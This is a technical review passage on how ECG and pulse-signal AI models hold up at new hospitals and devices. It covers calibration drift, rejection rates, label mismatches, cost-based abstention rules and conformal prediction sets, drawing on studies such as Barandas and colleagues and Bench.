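An external test needs separate patients. Developers should also keep at least one hospital and one type of device out of every stage of development, including pretraining, calibration and the choice of thresholds. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, split 1.45 million ECGs from the Montreal Heart Institute by patient, then tested two models on seven other health systems and four public collections. Both models had an AUROC of about 0.99 in Montreal and 0.98 elsewhere. But one model had been pretrained on 70% of the ECGs in one of the public collections, so that source was not new to it, although the test patients were.

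The labels must also mean the same thing in every dataset. For the Montreal models, two cardiologists independently sorted 10,075 different diagnostic phrases into 77 labels, and a third settled their disagreements. *A deep learning ECG model*, a study of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, had to use narrower or related diagnoses in two of its three outside datasets because they had no label for the condition itself.

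Everything else should stay fixed, including filters, temperature and thresholds. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) set its thresholds on data from the home hospital and kept them for the main tests elsewhere. Choosing a new threshold for each hospital can hide a serious failure. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, one model that predicts death from the ECG had a specificity of 75.8% at the medical centre that developed it. In the UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers, its specificity was 32.8%, so it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the people it should have cleared.

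Developers should report accuracy, calibration and the rejection rate together, because a model can keep its accuracy at a new hospital by rejecting far more recordings.

### One network, three sources of ECGs

Barandas and colleagues measured all three in their 2024 study. They used the network design that won the 2018 contest behind the CPSC data. The design is old, but few later studies report as much about results outside the training hospital. They trained on 80% of the CPSC recordings and held out 687 for internal testing, then tested externally on 4,301 recordings from Georgia and 20,214 from PTB-XL.

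The network gave independent probabilities for nine labels found in all three sources: normal, AF, first-degree AV block, left and right bundle branch block, atrial and ventricular premature beats, and ST depression and elevation. The team compared a single network with four other methods that each combined 15 passes, samples or networks. Unlike in the ordinary ensemble, each member of the bootstrap ensemble trains on a different random sample of the data.

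| Method | F1, CPSC | F1, Georgia | ECE, CPSC | ECE, Georgia | ECE, PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.826 | 0.715 | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.833 | 0.699 | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.830 | 0.715 | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.856 | 0.736 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.851 | 0.718 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.062 |

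The deep ensemble had the highest F1 score on both the original test data and the Georgia data, but its score fell from 0.856 on the original data to 0.736 on Georgia, and to 0.699 on the PTB-XL recordings with comparable labels. However, its calibration error stayed below 0.05 on both outside datasets, while the single network's more than doubled. The Laplace approximation made almost no difference to F1 score or calibration error.

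Monte Carlo dropout had a lower calibration error on the Georgia data than on data from the source it was trained on, even though it was less accurate on the Georgia data. It was probably underconfident on the original source, and the new data offset this, much as image corruption did for the newer photograph classifiers that Hekler and colleagues studied. A low calibration error at one new hospital therefore doesn't guarantee a low one at another.

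Performance also changed by very different amounts across diagnoses. The network recognised bundle branch block about as well in the outside data as in data from the original source, but its results for ST depression and elevation got much worse. Barandas and colleagues measured how far the network's internal features for each class had moved from those in the training data. The classes whose features had moved furthest lost the most performance, and the correlation had an absolute value of 0.92. The calculation needs labels for the new recordings, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

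### Two meanings of "normal"

These distances also revealed a labelling problem. PTB-XL has separate labels for a normal ECG and for sinus rhythm. The sinus rhythm label describes only the rhythm, so it can also apply to a patient with an infarction. The organisers of the 2020 PhysioNet contest merged the two labels. As a result, 89% of the PTB-XL recordings in the study had the "normal" label, compared with 13% in CPSC, where the label originally meant a normal ECG.

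With the merged label, the ensemble's F1 score on PTB-XL was 0.559. It rose to 0.699 when the team used only the "normal" recordings whose original label matched the training data. This increase of 0.14 is larger than the drop between CPSC and Georgia. Barandas and colleagues found no information on how the Georgia label was originally defined, so mismatched labels may also explain part of that drop.

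New machines and patients account for only part of the rest of the drop. Half of the outside recordings also had diagnoses that were not among the nine labels, and a second disease can change the features a network uses to recognise the first.

### The same threshold in each place

The team then rejected the recordings on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. They set the disagreement threshold to reject 15% of the training recordings and used the same threshold on every dataset.

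| Test recordings | Rejected | F1, all recordings | F1, answered recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | 20.7% | 0.856 | 0.915 |
| Georgia | 38.5% | 0.736 | 0.844 |
| PTB-XL, comparable labels | 31.7% | 0.699 | 0.795 |
| PTB-XL, only unseen infarction | 63.4% | | |
| PTB-XL, only unseen hypertrophy | 66.6% | | |

Rejection helped at every hospital. In Georgia, the ensemble did nearly as well on the recordings it answered as it had on all recordings from its home hospital, but it answered only 61.5% of the Georgia recordings. The study's other rates imply that, with the same threshold, about one in ten answered recordings had an error at the home hospital, compared with about one in five in Georgia and one in four on PTB-XL.

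The rejection rate is a useful early warning because a hospital can measure it without labels. If a model rejected 21% of recordings at its original hospital but rejects 39% at a new one, the developers should check a sample of its answers before anyone relies on them.

The two groups with only unseen diseases contained 3,767 recordings. The ensemble rejected almost two-thirds of them and classified the other 1,330 or so, although none of its nine labels described their diseases.

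### New disease or new hospital?

Barandas and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each uncertainty score separated the unseen diseases from the CPSC test recordings.

| Score | Infarction | Hypertrophy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.794 | 0.764 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic part | 0.751 | 0.787 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, aleatoric part | 0.773 | 0.719 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic part | 0.450 | 0.529 |
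| Single network, maximum probability | 0.758 | 0.702 |
| Single network, energy | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| Single network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.614 | 0.569 |

For infarction, the epistemic part of the Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty did worse than guessing, while the aleatoric part reached 0.773. This is further evidence that the usual formula does not reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did no better on infarction than the network's maximum probability, and the Mahalanobis distance did far worse.

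Even 0.794 is probably too high, because the unseen diseases came from PTB-XL and the comparison recordings from CPSC. The ensemble rejected 31.7% of the more familiar PTB-XL recordings but only 20.7% of those from CPSC, which suggests that the source mattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues took both groups from PTB-XL, their ensemble reached only 0.692 for infarction. The two studies used different networks and different known diseases, so the gap of 0.10 can't be attributed to the hospital alone, but it is in the expected direction.

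### Adding hospitals to the training data

Training on more than one source is a natural remedy. Barandas and colleagues also tried this, again using the PTB-XL recordings with comparable labels.

| Training data | F1, CPSC | F1, Georgia | F1, PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | 0.856 | 0.736 (new) | 0.699 (new) |
| CPSC and PTB-XL | 0.807 | 0.741 (new) | 0.891 |
| CPSC and Georgia | 0.849 | 0.818 | 0.728 (new) |
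| Georgia and PTB-XL | 0.722 (new) | 0.832 | 0.885 |
| All three | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.884 |

The models scored above 0.80 on every source in their training data and below 0.75 on every new source. Adding PTB-XL to the training data raised the score on PTB-XL by 0.19 but the score on Georgia by only 0.005. Training on two sources can't show what training on many more would do, but these results give little reason to expect that adding data from a second hospital will prepare a model for a third.

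Retraining on local data helped more. The team retrained the ensemble on recordings from one outside source, adding the 400 it was most uncertain about each time. After about 2,000 recordings, the ensemble did about as well on that source as on its original data. Choosing recordings at random also worked, but took more recordings. A hospital that can label a few thousand of its own ECGs may therefore gain more from them than from a larger collection made elsewhere, though it needs to keep some out of training to test the retrained model.

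### A marketed model in four health systems

In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested software from the company Anumana that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. It detects a low ejection fraction, meaning that the left ventricle pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. The study included 16,000 patients from four US health systems that were not involved in the original training. Each patient had an ECG and an ultrasound measurement made within 30 days of each other. The researchers fixed the model and its threshold in advance.

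On the 13,960 ECGs that the software accepted, its AUROC was 0.92. It detected 84.5% of patients with a low ejection fraction and correctly ruled it out in 83.6% of the others. Both rates were above 80% at every site. This is strong evidence that an ECG model can keep its accuracy in new hospitals, at least for this task. A September 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, combined this study with four other external tests and found similar average sensitivity (86%) and specificity (79%).

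The main difficulty was that the software rejected 2,040 ECGs, 1,719 of them because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. Rejections varied widely between health systems. Each supplied 4,000 patients, but the software rejected 32 ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 1,283 (32%) from Montefiore in New York. If every rejected ECG counts as an error, sensitivity falls to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. This calculation is deliberately harsh, because a missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong one, but a hospital with the wrong filter setting would get much less use from the software than the headline figures suggest.

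The study also excluded patients with pacemaker rhythms because the software is not designed for them. Anumana paid for the study, and several of the researchers work for the company or helped invent the algorithm. The Mayo Clinic, which did the analysis, has licensed the technology to Anumana and may profit from it. The software gives only a positive or negative result, as US rules for this type of device currently require, so doctors don't receive a probability that could be checked for calibration. In the study, 30.5% of patients with a positive result had a low ejection fraction.

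### Good ranking with inflated probabilities

*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Ozek, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) did report probabilities for the same condition. The team trained three networks on 10,142 patients and tested them on 4,092 patients from three other sites. The AUROC was 0.880 on the internal test and 0.878 at the new sites, so patients were ranked by risk about equally well in both. But the average predicted risk at the new sites was 28.4%, while only 8.72% of the patients there had the condition.

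This error came from the training method rather than the new hospitals. The team had deliberately given extra weight to patients with a low ejection fraction, which made the condition seem more common than it was. All the predicted risks were too high by about the same amount in log-odds, so a predicted risk of 45% corresponded to a real one of about 10%. Temperature scaling could not have corrected this, because it leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. Ozek and colleagues used Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. They fitted both numbers on internal data. At the new sites, the average predicted risk fell to 8.6% and the Brier score improved from 0.121 to 0.061.

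The correction carried over to the three new sites under favourable conditions. They belonged to the same three health systems as the training sites, and low ejection fraction was almost equally common in both groups (8.71% and 8.72%). In general screening, perhaps only 2% of people would have a low ejection fraction. Even if the ECGs of sick and healthy people looked the same as before, a stated risk of 30% would correspond to a true risk of only about 8%. A model can therefore need recalibration in a new place even when its AUROC is unchanged.

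The AUROC also varied by site, from 0.836 in Texas to 0.917 at Sharp HealthCare, which the combined value does not show. Specificity was 81.0% overall but 70.2% in patients with AF.

### When a network recognises the machine

A model sometimes fails elsewhere because it has learned features of the recording equipment. If a hospital uses one ECG machine mainly for its sickest patients, that machine's effects on the signal help predict disease there but not in other hospitals.

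*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a classifier relies on the recording device, without requiring data from a new hospital. The method leaves a pretrained network unchanged and trains two simple classifiers on its features. One learns from data in which device and diagnosis are linked, and the other from the same data reweighted to remove the link. The method then reweights the test recordings to reverse the link. If the first classifier loses clearly more AUROC than the second, the first classifier relies on the device.

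The first test of the method used EEGs in which the diagnosis had been deliberately linked to the reference electrode. Reversing that link lowered the first classifier's AUROC by 0.20 to 0.22 and did not affect the second classifier. On PTB-XL, a classifier built on ECGFounder also relied on the recording device. Removing one direction from the network's features eliminated 91% of the extra loss. This remedy did not suit another model, CLEF-Small, because the direction also contained diagnostic information, and removing it would have lowered AUROC by 0.039.

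Mussabayeva and colleagues also found that a network's features can contain information about the recording device that the classifier doesn't use. In PTB-XL, the network whose features revealed least about the device did worst on new data, but in one EEG dataset, the networks whose features revealed most did worst. Developers therefore have to test a classifier's predictions to find out whether it uses information about the device.

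### From hospital ECGs to home recordings

A change of device can also remove most of the signal. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) tested eight pretrained models using only lead I, the arm-to-arm lead that a smartwatch records. On the full set of PTB-XL labels, ST-MEM and HuBERT-ECG had AUROCs of about 0.52, close to guessing. ECGFounder reached 0.661, and RELAY, which the study introduced, reached 0.763. Some loss is unavoidable because one lead cannot show every condition in PTB-XL. On CODE-15%, a Brazilian collection with only six diagnoses, ECGFounder and RELAY both scored above 0.95.

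Including home recordings in the training data can make a model more accurate on such recordings. Jabareen (2026), in *From clinic to couch*, trained models on different mixtures of clinic ECGs, long-term recordings and ECGs that patients recorded at home. The test set contained 500 home recordings with sinus rhythm and 500 with AF. A larger share of home recordings in training raised accuracy from 91.7% to 94.8%, reducing the number of errors from 83 to 52.

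Monte Carlo dropout consistently gave higher uncertainty for a type of ECG that was scarce in the model's training data. This is encouraging, but average uncertainty can rise without being high on the recordings the model got wrong.

### Blood pressure on four outside datasets

Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, tested whether uncertainty grows as much as error. They trained networks to estimate blood pressure from the pulse signals of surgical patients, then applied them to four outside datasets. The last column below gives the Winkler score (lower is better), which is the width of each predicted range plus a penalty when the true pressure falls outside it. All results are for systolic pressure, and each is the best that any method achieved.

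| Test data | People | Signal length | Average error | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical patients (home) | 144 | 10 s | 12.2 mmHg | 62 |
| BCG, mostly healthy volunteers | 40 | 5 s | 10.7 mmHg | 58 |
| Sensors, intensive care | 1,195 | 5 s | 17.4 mmHg | 98 |
| UCI, intensive care | 10,793 | 5 s | 18.8 mmHg | 106 |
| PPGBP, people with heart or vessel disease | 218 | 2.1 s | 16.8 mmHg | 89 |

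The estimates were worse in three of the four outside datasets. The exception was the dataset of healthy volunteers, which was easier because their blood pressure varied less than that of the surgical patients. The four datasets are not fully independent, because both intensive care datasets come from versions of the same database, MIMIC.

For networks that predicted a variance but did not use dropout, uncertainty rose much less than error on PPGBP. Their average error rose 51%, from 12.8 mmHg on data from the same source as their training data to 19.3 mmHg on PPGBP, while their uncertainty rose only 15%, from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg. In an ensemble of five such networks, disagreement between members rose more sharply, from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg, and the error on PPGBP was lower, at 16.8 mmHg.

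Correcting the ensemble's ranges with conformal prediction, fitted on home data, improved its Winkler score on PPGBP from 100 to 89. This looks better than Bench and colleagues' earlier result, in which the same kind of correction sometimes made ranges less reliable for new patients. Both findings can be true because the Winkler score measures the trade-off between narrow ranges and few misses, while the earlier test measured whether the ranges contained the intended share of true values. Neither correction brought the scores on the three harder datasets close to those on home data.

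Moulaeifard and colleagues' margins of error are probably too small, because the team resampled signal segments, many of which came from the same person. Mussabayeva and colleagues examined this problem in an EEG dataset with 15,312 test trials from four people. Resampling trials instead of people would have made the margins 14 to 31 times too narrow.

### Changing the signal to suit the network

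Developers can alter signals from a new device to resemble a network's training data instead of retraining the network. This is a form of domain adaptation. Bench tried it in April 2026 with a network that detects atrial fibrillation (AF) from pulse signals. He added random noise to the test signals, then used a second network, trained on pairs of noisy and clean signals, to remove it.

| Test signals | AUROC | AF detected at 80% specificity |
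|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 71% |
| With added noise | 0.75 | 45% |
| Cleaned | 0.80 | 56% |
| Cleaned, least uncertain 75% | 0.85 | 70% |

Cleaning recovered about half of the lost AUROC. The apparent full recovery in the last row leaves out the hardest quarter of the signals, and dropping the most uncertain quarter of the original signals would probably have raised their score too. Cleaning also did not correct the network's most confident misses of AF, described earlier.

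The experiment differs greatly from a real change of device because the noise was artificial and of the same kind in training and testing. For a new watch, developers would need either pairs of signals from the old and new sensors, recorded at the same time on the same people, or a method that works without pairs. Bench presents the study mainly as a demonstration of how to judge altered signals by their effect on the final diagnosis.

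### Calibration of pretrained and general-purpose models

There is still little evidence on how well large pretrained ECG models are calibrated in new hospitals. Comparisons usually rank them by AUROC, as *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) does for diagnosis, but a model can have a good AUROC and still give badly inflated probabilities, as the model of Ozek and colleagues did. Evidence is also lacking beyond pretrained models. *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure*, a 2026 review of ECG models for one common form of heart failure, found that none of the included studies had formally assessed calibration.

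General-purpose models that accept images and text have so far read ECGs poorly. In *CardioBench* (2026), a July test of such models on heart care, ECG reading was the weakest task. The best model scored 20 on ECGs, while scores for other heart images ranged from 35 to 52. In *ECG-R1* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 31 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 80 for the researchers' own ECG model. GPT-5.1 is now old, and its successors may do better.

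Accuracy this low makes calibration especially important, but most of the evidence comes from other areas of medicine. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites several studies in which medical image-and-text models reported more confidence than their accuracy justified, by amounts that varied between specialties. One reason is that these models generate statements such as "90% confident" as text, and training may never have tied that number to the chance of being right. ECG benchmarks can also miss the problem because of the recordings they exclude. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) leaves out borderline and ambiguous recordings, which makes its reference answers more reliable but removes the cases in which a model should be least confident.

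## Deciding when the model should abstain

Even a well-tested classifier will receive recordings that it is likely to misclassify, and it can abstain from classifying them. Developers choose an uncertainty score, such as the disagreement among models in an ensemble, and set a threshold above which the classifier abstains. Abstaining makes the remaining classifications more accurate only if wrong ones tend to have higher scores than right ones.

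### Error against retained fraction

Developers test an uncertainty threshold by rejecting the labelled test recordings that exceed it and measuring the error rate among the rest. Repeating this at every possible threshold gives a curve of error against retained fraction, the share of recordings that the model answers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the curve to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Most machine learning papers call the retained fraction "coverage", which has a different meaning for the prediction sets described below.

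Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 ECGs wrong, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 most uncertain recordings. Rejecting these 200 leaves 40 errors in 800 answers, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Rejecting 200 at random would leave it at about 10%. If the uncertainty score were higher for every error than for any correct answer, rejecting 100 recordings would remove all the errors. The table extends this invented example to stricter thresholds.

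| Recordings answered | Errors left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 600 | 24 | 4% |
| 400 | 18 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 15 | 7.5% |

Beyond a certain point, rejecting more recordings raises the error rate. Fifteen of the errors are among the 200 most confident answers, so every threshold in the table accepts them, while stricter thresholds reject more of the correct answers. None of these thresholds brings the error rate below 4%. The PPG network that answered "no AF" for every AF recording in its lowest-entropy group made the same kind of confident errors. Only a different score, a better network or a separate check can catch them.

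*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that pooling predictions from several training runs can also change the area under the curve appreciably, because each run had its own temperature and so its confidences are on a slightly different scale.

A device receives recordings one at a time, so it cannot sort them and reject the worst fifth. It needs a fixed threshold, which developers choose on held-out recordings. The share of recordings it rejects can then change a great deal in use, as it did when Barandas and colleagues applied one threshold to recordings from other hospitals.

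### Four outcomes

A threshold divides the answers into four groups. These are the counts for the 1,000 ECGs when the network rejects 200.

| | Certain (answered) | Uncertain (rejected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In this table, the threshold rejects 60 of the 100 errors (60%) and keeps 760 of the 900 correct answers (84%). The network had misclassified only 60 of the 200 rejected recordings (30%), so a cardiologist who reviews them will mostly confirm the network's classifications. Of the 800 answers that the doctor receives, 95% are right.

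The threshold halves the error rate here, but uncertainty accuracy, the measure that made UCTECG-Net look good, is only 82%. It would be 90% if every answer were marked as certain. The measure counts a needless rejection as being as bad as a confident error, which is rarely true in medicine. Reporting the numbers of confident errors and rejections separately is more informative.

### Gains that depend on the rejection rate

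The 2017 PhysioNet contest data are well suited to testing abstention because many of the recordings are hard to read. *A Novel Deep Ensemble Method for Selective Classification of Electrocardiograms* (2024) trained an ensemble on them to detect AF and added a step that withholds uncertain answers. In five-fold cross-validation, this step raised sensitivity from 83.5% to 92.8%, specificity from 98.4% to 99.7% and the F1 score from 0.847 to 0.919.

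The study's abstract reports these gains but not the share of recordings rejected, and the gains mean little without that figure. Sensitivity after rejection counts only the AF recordings that the model classified. If the model classified 70 of every 100 AF recordings and detected AF in 65 of them, its sensitivity would be 93%, but it would have detected fewer cases than the 83 or 84 it detected when it classified every recording.

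*A Deep Bayesian Neural Network for Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification with Rejection* (2022) reports results for 12-lead ECGs with nine classes. At the strictest threshold, the network's average F1 score rose from 0.664 to 0.869, but it answered only 45% of recordings. That is a large gain, but a clinic would still have to read more than half of its ECGs without the network's help.

Filtering does not always help. *CAP* (2026) lists published results for AF detection from pulse signals. DeepBeat had an F1 score of 0.652 on the whole test set and 0.646 on the 28% that passed its filter. BayesBeat's score rose from 0.671 to 0.754 on the 54% it retained, but the margin of error on the filtered score was 0.234, so even that gain could be due to chance.

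A stricter confidence threshold may also mainly exclude patients with disease. When Rahman and colleagues raised the threshold for their AF networks from 0.55 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, F1 scores generally rose, but some methods, including the snapshot ensemble, rejected large numbers of true AF segments. The batch and packed ensembles rejected the fewest. They report rejection counts only for the LTAF database, which also supplied training data. On the third database, the packed ensemble misclassified 42% of the segments without AF as AF, so its low rejection rate on LTAF is not evidence that it would abstain when it should on other data.

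Lim and colleagues describe how a defibrillator algorithm's reported performance depends on whether undecided analyses are counted. One commercial algorithm, cprINSIGHT, reaches no decision in about 30% of clinical analyses, and its published performance covers only the remaining 70%. Another, AWC, pauses chest compressions to check a cleaner signal whenever it detects a shockable rhythm, which happens in 27.7% of analyses. Lim and colleagues instead kept undecided segments in the denominator of every rate. Their own system left only 1.07 to 1.48% of segments undecided when compression noise had the same power as the ECG. This low abstention rate also has a drawback, because the system's two networks sometimes both recommended a shock for asystole.

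Two classifiers that can abstain are comparable only when they classify the same fraction of recordings, or when the results for both include abstentions. Developers should also report the fraction classified for each diagnosis.

### Bringing in costs

A missed case of atrial fibrillation can lead to a stroke, while a false alarm usually leads to another test, so a threshold that treats both errors alike is hard to justify.

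Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a recording shows AF, *C*_FP the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN the cost of a miss. Assume that correct answers cost nothing. Answering "AF" then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FP, and answering "no AF" has an expected cost of *p* *C*_FN. "AF" is the cheaper answer when

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If missing atrial fibrillation (AF) is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for reporting AF is 1/5, or 0.2. The network should then report AF even when its predicted probability is fairly low.

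Abstaining also has drawbacks, such as taking up a cardiologist's time. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the classic solution, Chow's rule, which withholds an answer when the expected loss from giving one is too high. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 4 and a review has a loss of 0.5. If *p* is the probability of AF, answering "no AF" has a lower expected loss than a review when *p* is below 0.125, and answering "AF" does when *p* is above 0.5. The network should send everything in between for review. If a review had a loss above 0.8, the network should never abstain, because the better answer never has an expected loss above 0.8.

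The review range is centred below 50%. Recordings with AF probabilities of 0.15 and 0.40 have the same expected loss of 0.6, the first from a possible miss and the second from a possible false alarm. A rule that rejects the probabilities closest to 50% would reject the second recording well before the first.

The decision to abstain depends on calibration. If the network outputs 0.10 when the true probability of AF is 0.20, it will answer "no AF" at an expected loss of 0.8 units, compared with 0.5 for a review.

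### Rejecting pulse recordings by expected cost

In *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, Bench (2026) compared these two ways of choosing what to reject. He trained a convolutional network to detect AF on the same wrist PPG data that Bench and colleagues used in their 2025 comparison. The 15,377 test recordings came from the same 24 people as in that comparison. Venn–Abers calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.087 to 0.059.

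He then scaled each test signal to a range of 0 to 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6. At 0.3, false alarms rose from 409 to 3,746, while misses fell from 3,464 to 2,867, because the network labeled more signals as AF overall. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the counts that Bench reports.

| Added noise | Missed AF | False alarms | Error rate, all recordings | Error rate, most confident half |
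|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,464 | 409 | 25.2% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 3,299 | 1,806 | 33.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.3 | 2,867 | 3,746 | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| 0.6 | 423 | 8,892 | 60.6% | 60.5% |

On the original signals, rejecting the least confident half of the answers cut the error rate by almost two-thirds. With noise of 0.3 or more, rejection did not reduce the error rate, because the confident answers were wrong as often as the rest. With noise of 0.6, the network answered "AF" for 93% of recordings, including every recording in the most confident half. A doctor relying on the confidence threshold would have had no warning that it had stopped working. A quality check before the classifier might well have caught noise this strong.

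The confidence rule improved results on clean signals, but it also disadvantaged people with AF by rejecting 67% of the recordings that showed AF, compared with 39% of those that did not.

For the cost comparison, Bench put a false alarm at $690, the price of a two-week patch monitor and a doctor's visit. He calculated the cost of a miss by multiplying the $44,929 cost of treating a stroke by the patient's chance of having one within a year. That chance was 2.5%, 3.7% or 5.5%, depending on the patient's other risk factors, so a miss cost $1,123, $1,662 or $2,471. The formula above then gives AF thresholds of 0.381, 0.293 and 0.218. The confidence rule used a threshold of 0.5 and rejected the probabilities closest to it. The expected-cost rule used the lower thresholds and rejected the answers with the highest expected cost.

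The next table shows how much the expected-cost rule changed the average cost of the answered recordings, compared with the confidence rule. Each figure is an average over retained fractions from 10% to 100%, and a minus sign means the expected-cost rule gave a lower cost.

| Added noise | Stroke risk 2.5% | Stroke risk 3.7% | Stroke risk 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5% | −8.1% | −13.2% |
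| 0.1 | −0.1% | −3.3% | −10.9% |
| 0.3 | +0.5% | −3.8% | −12.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.0% | −0.2% | −0.5% |

Rejecting by expected cost was clearly better when a miss was weighted much more heavily than a false alarm and the noise was at most moderate. Its advantage was generally greatest when the network still classified most recordings. When the two errors were weighted similarly, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Under the heaviest noise, there was little useful information for either rule to use.

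Much of the advantage came from the lower threshold for answering "AF" rather than from better choices of which recordings to reject. When Bench gave both rules the same threshold of 0.5, the savings on the original signals shrank to 1.5%, 3.0% and 5.5%. With that shared threshold and noise of 0.1, the expected-cost rule was slightly worse at the two lower stroke risks. A clinic could therefore get a good part of the benefit just by lowering its threshold for answering "AF".

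Bench calls the cost model a toy, and it does leave out a lot. The model drops rejected recordings from the calculation, assuming that the wearer can take another measurement at negligible cost and that the new one will be conclusive. Under that assumption, rejecting every recording would minimize the total cost, so the model can be used to compare two rules at the same retained fraction but not to choose how much to reject. It also counts a year's stroke risk for every 25-second recording in which AF is missed, although a watch that misses AF once may detect it an hour later.

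The results also depend heavily on the assumption that correct answers cost nothing. The costs Bench lists for a correct AF diagnosis, including anticoagulant drugs and the bleeding they sometimes cause, total about $4,116 in the first year. That is more than the expected cost of a miss in all three versions of the model. If he had included these costs, the cheapest policy would have been never to diagnose AF. He set them to zero to isolate the cost of wrong decisions, which is reasonable, but it means the dollar figures do not measure what is best for patients.

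The sample is also small. Bench's margins of error come from resampling recordings, and he warns that they do not show how much the results would vary between people.

### Prediction sets

An uncertain classifier can also output several possible diagnoses instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction turns a network's probabilities into a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, called the coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and separate labelled recordings for calibration.

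1. For each calibration recording, compute a score that is high when the network did badly. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) gives a common choice, which is 1 minus the probability of the true class. If an AF recording got an AF probability of 0.9, its score is 0.1.
2. Sort the *n* scores and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 90.
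3. For a new recording, keep every class whose score is no higher than this value. If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, keep every class with a probability of at least 0.28.

Here are two invented ECGs that both show AF.

| ECG | Normal | AF | Other rhythm | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.38 | AF, other rhythm |
| Confidently wrong | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Normal |

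A prediction set with two rhythms is useful because it shows the doctor which two to distinguish. A set with a single wrong class looks just like a confident correct answer. A 90% target allows one miss in ten, but the method doesn't identify which sets are the misses. If the patient has a disease outside the network's list, no set can contain the right answer.

The guarantee holds if the 99 calibration recordings and the new one are exchangeable, which Venn–Abers calibration also requires. The new recording's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true for any network, however bad its probabilities, although a poor network produces larger sets.

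The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) notes that the coverage achieved varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 calibration recordings, the standard deviation of the coverage is about three percentage points.

Exchangeability fails when the patients or devices change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease from patient data. Four met a 90% coverage target on data from the original source, but coverage was below 30% for all five on a sample of hospital records from elsewhere. The coverage guarantee can also fail when the prevalence of each disease changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker,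 2025) showed this by changing only the mix of labels in a set of tissue images. For images from new clinics, recalibrating with 1,000 of them restored the intended coverage, but each new clinic would need its own labelled set.

### Average coverage and rare diseases

Prediction sets can average 90% coverage and still cover a rare disease very poorly. Suppose 90% of patients have a normal rhythm and 10% have AF. Sets that contain the true class for 96% of normal recordings but only 36% of AF recordings still reach 90% overall. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested prediction sets on seven skin conditions, the sets met their overall target but covered harmless moles too often and every other condition, including melanoma, too rarely.

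A separate threshold for each class solves this in principle. Developers compute each threshold only from recordings of that class, so the AF threshold comes from AF recordings alone. Each class then has its own guarantee, but it also needs enough calibration cases. With a 10% error rate and fewer than nine cases of a disease, *k* is larger than the number of scores, and the only valid rule is to include that disease in every set. Second-degree AV block is so rare in PTB-XL that calibrating on a tenth of the dataset would put it in every patient's set.

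*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) offers a compromise that guarantees a target level for the plain average of the class coverages, so rare classes count as much as common ones. In the example above, that average is only 66%, so the method would have to enlarge the prediction sets. One disease can still have poor coverage if others make up for it.

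### Why prediction sets do not replace a threshold

The guarantee covers all prediction sets together, not the single-class sets alone. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore argue that it is a mistake to answer whenever the set contains one class and abstain otherwise, a rule they have seen in several publications.

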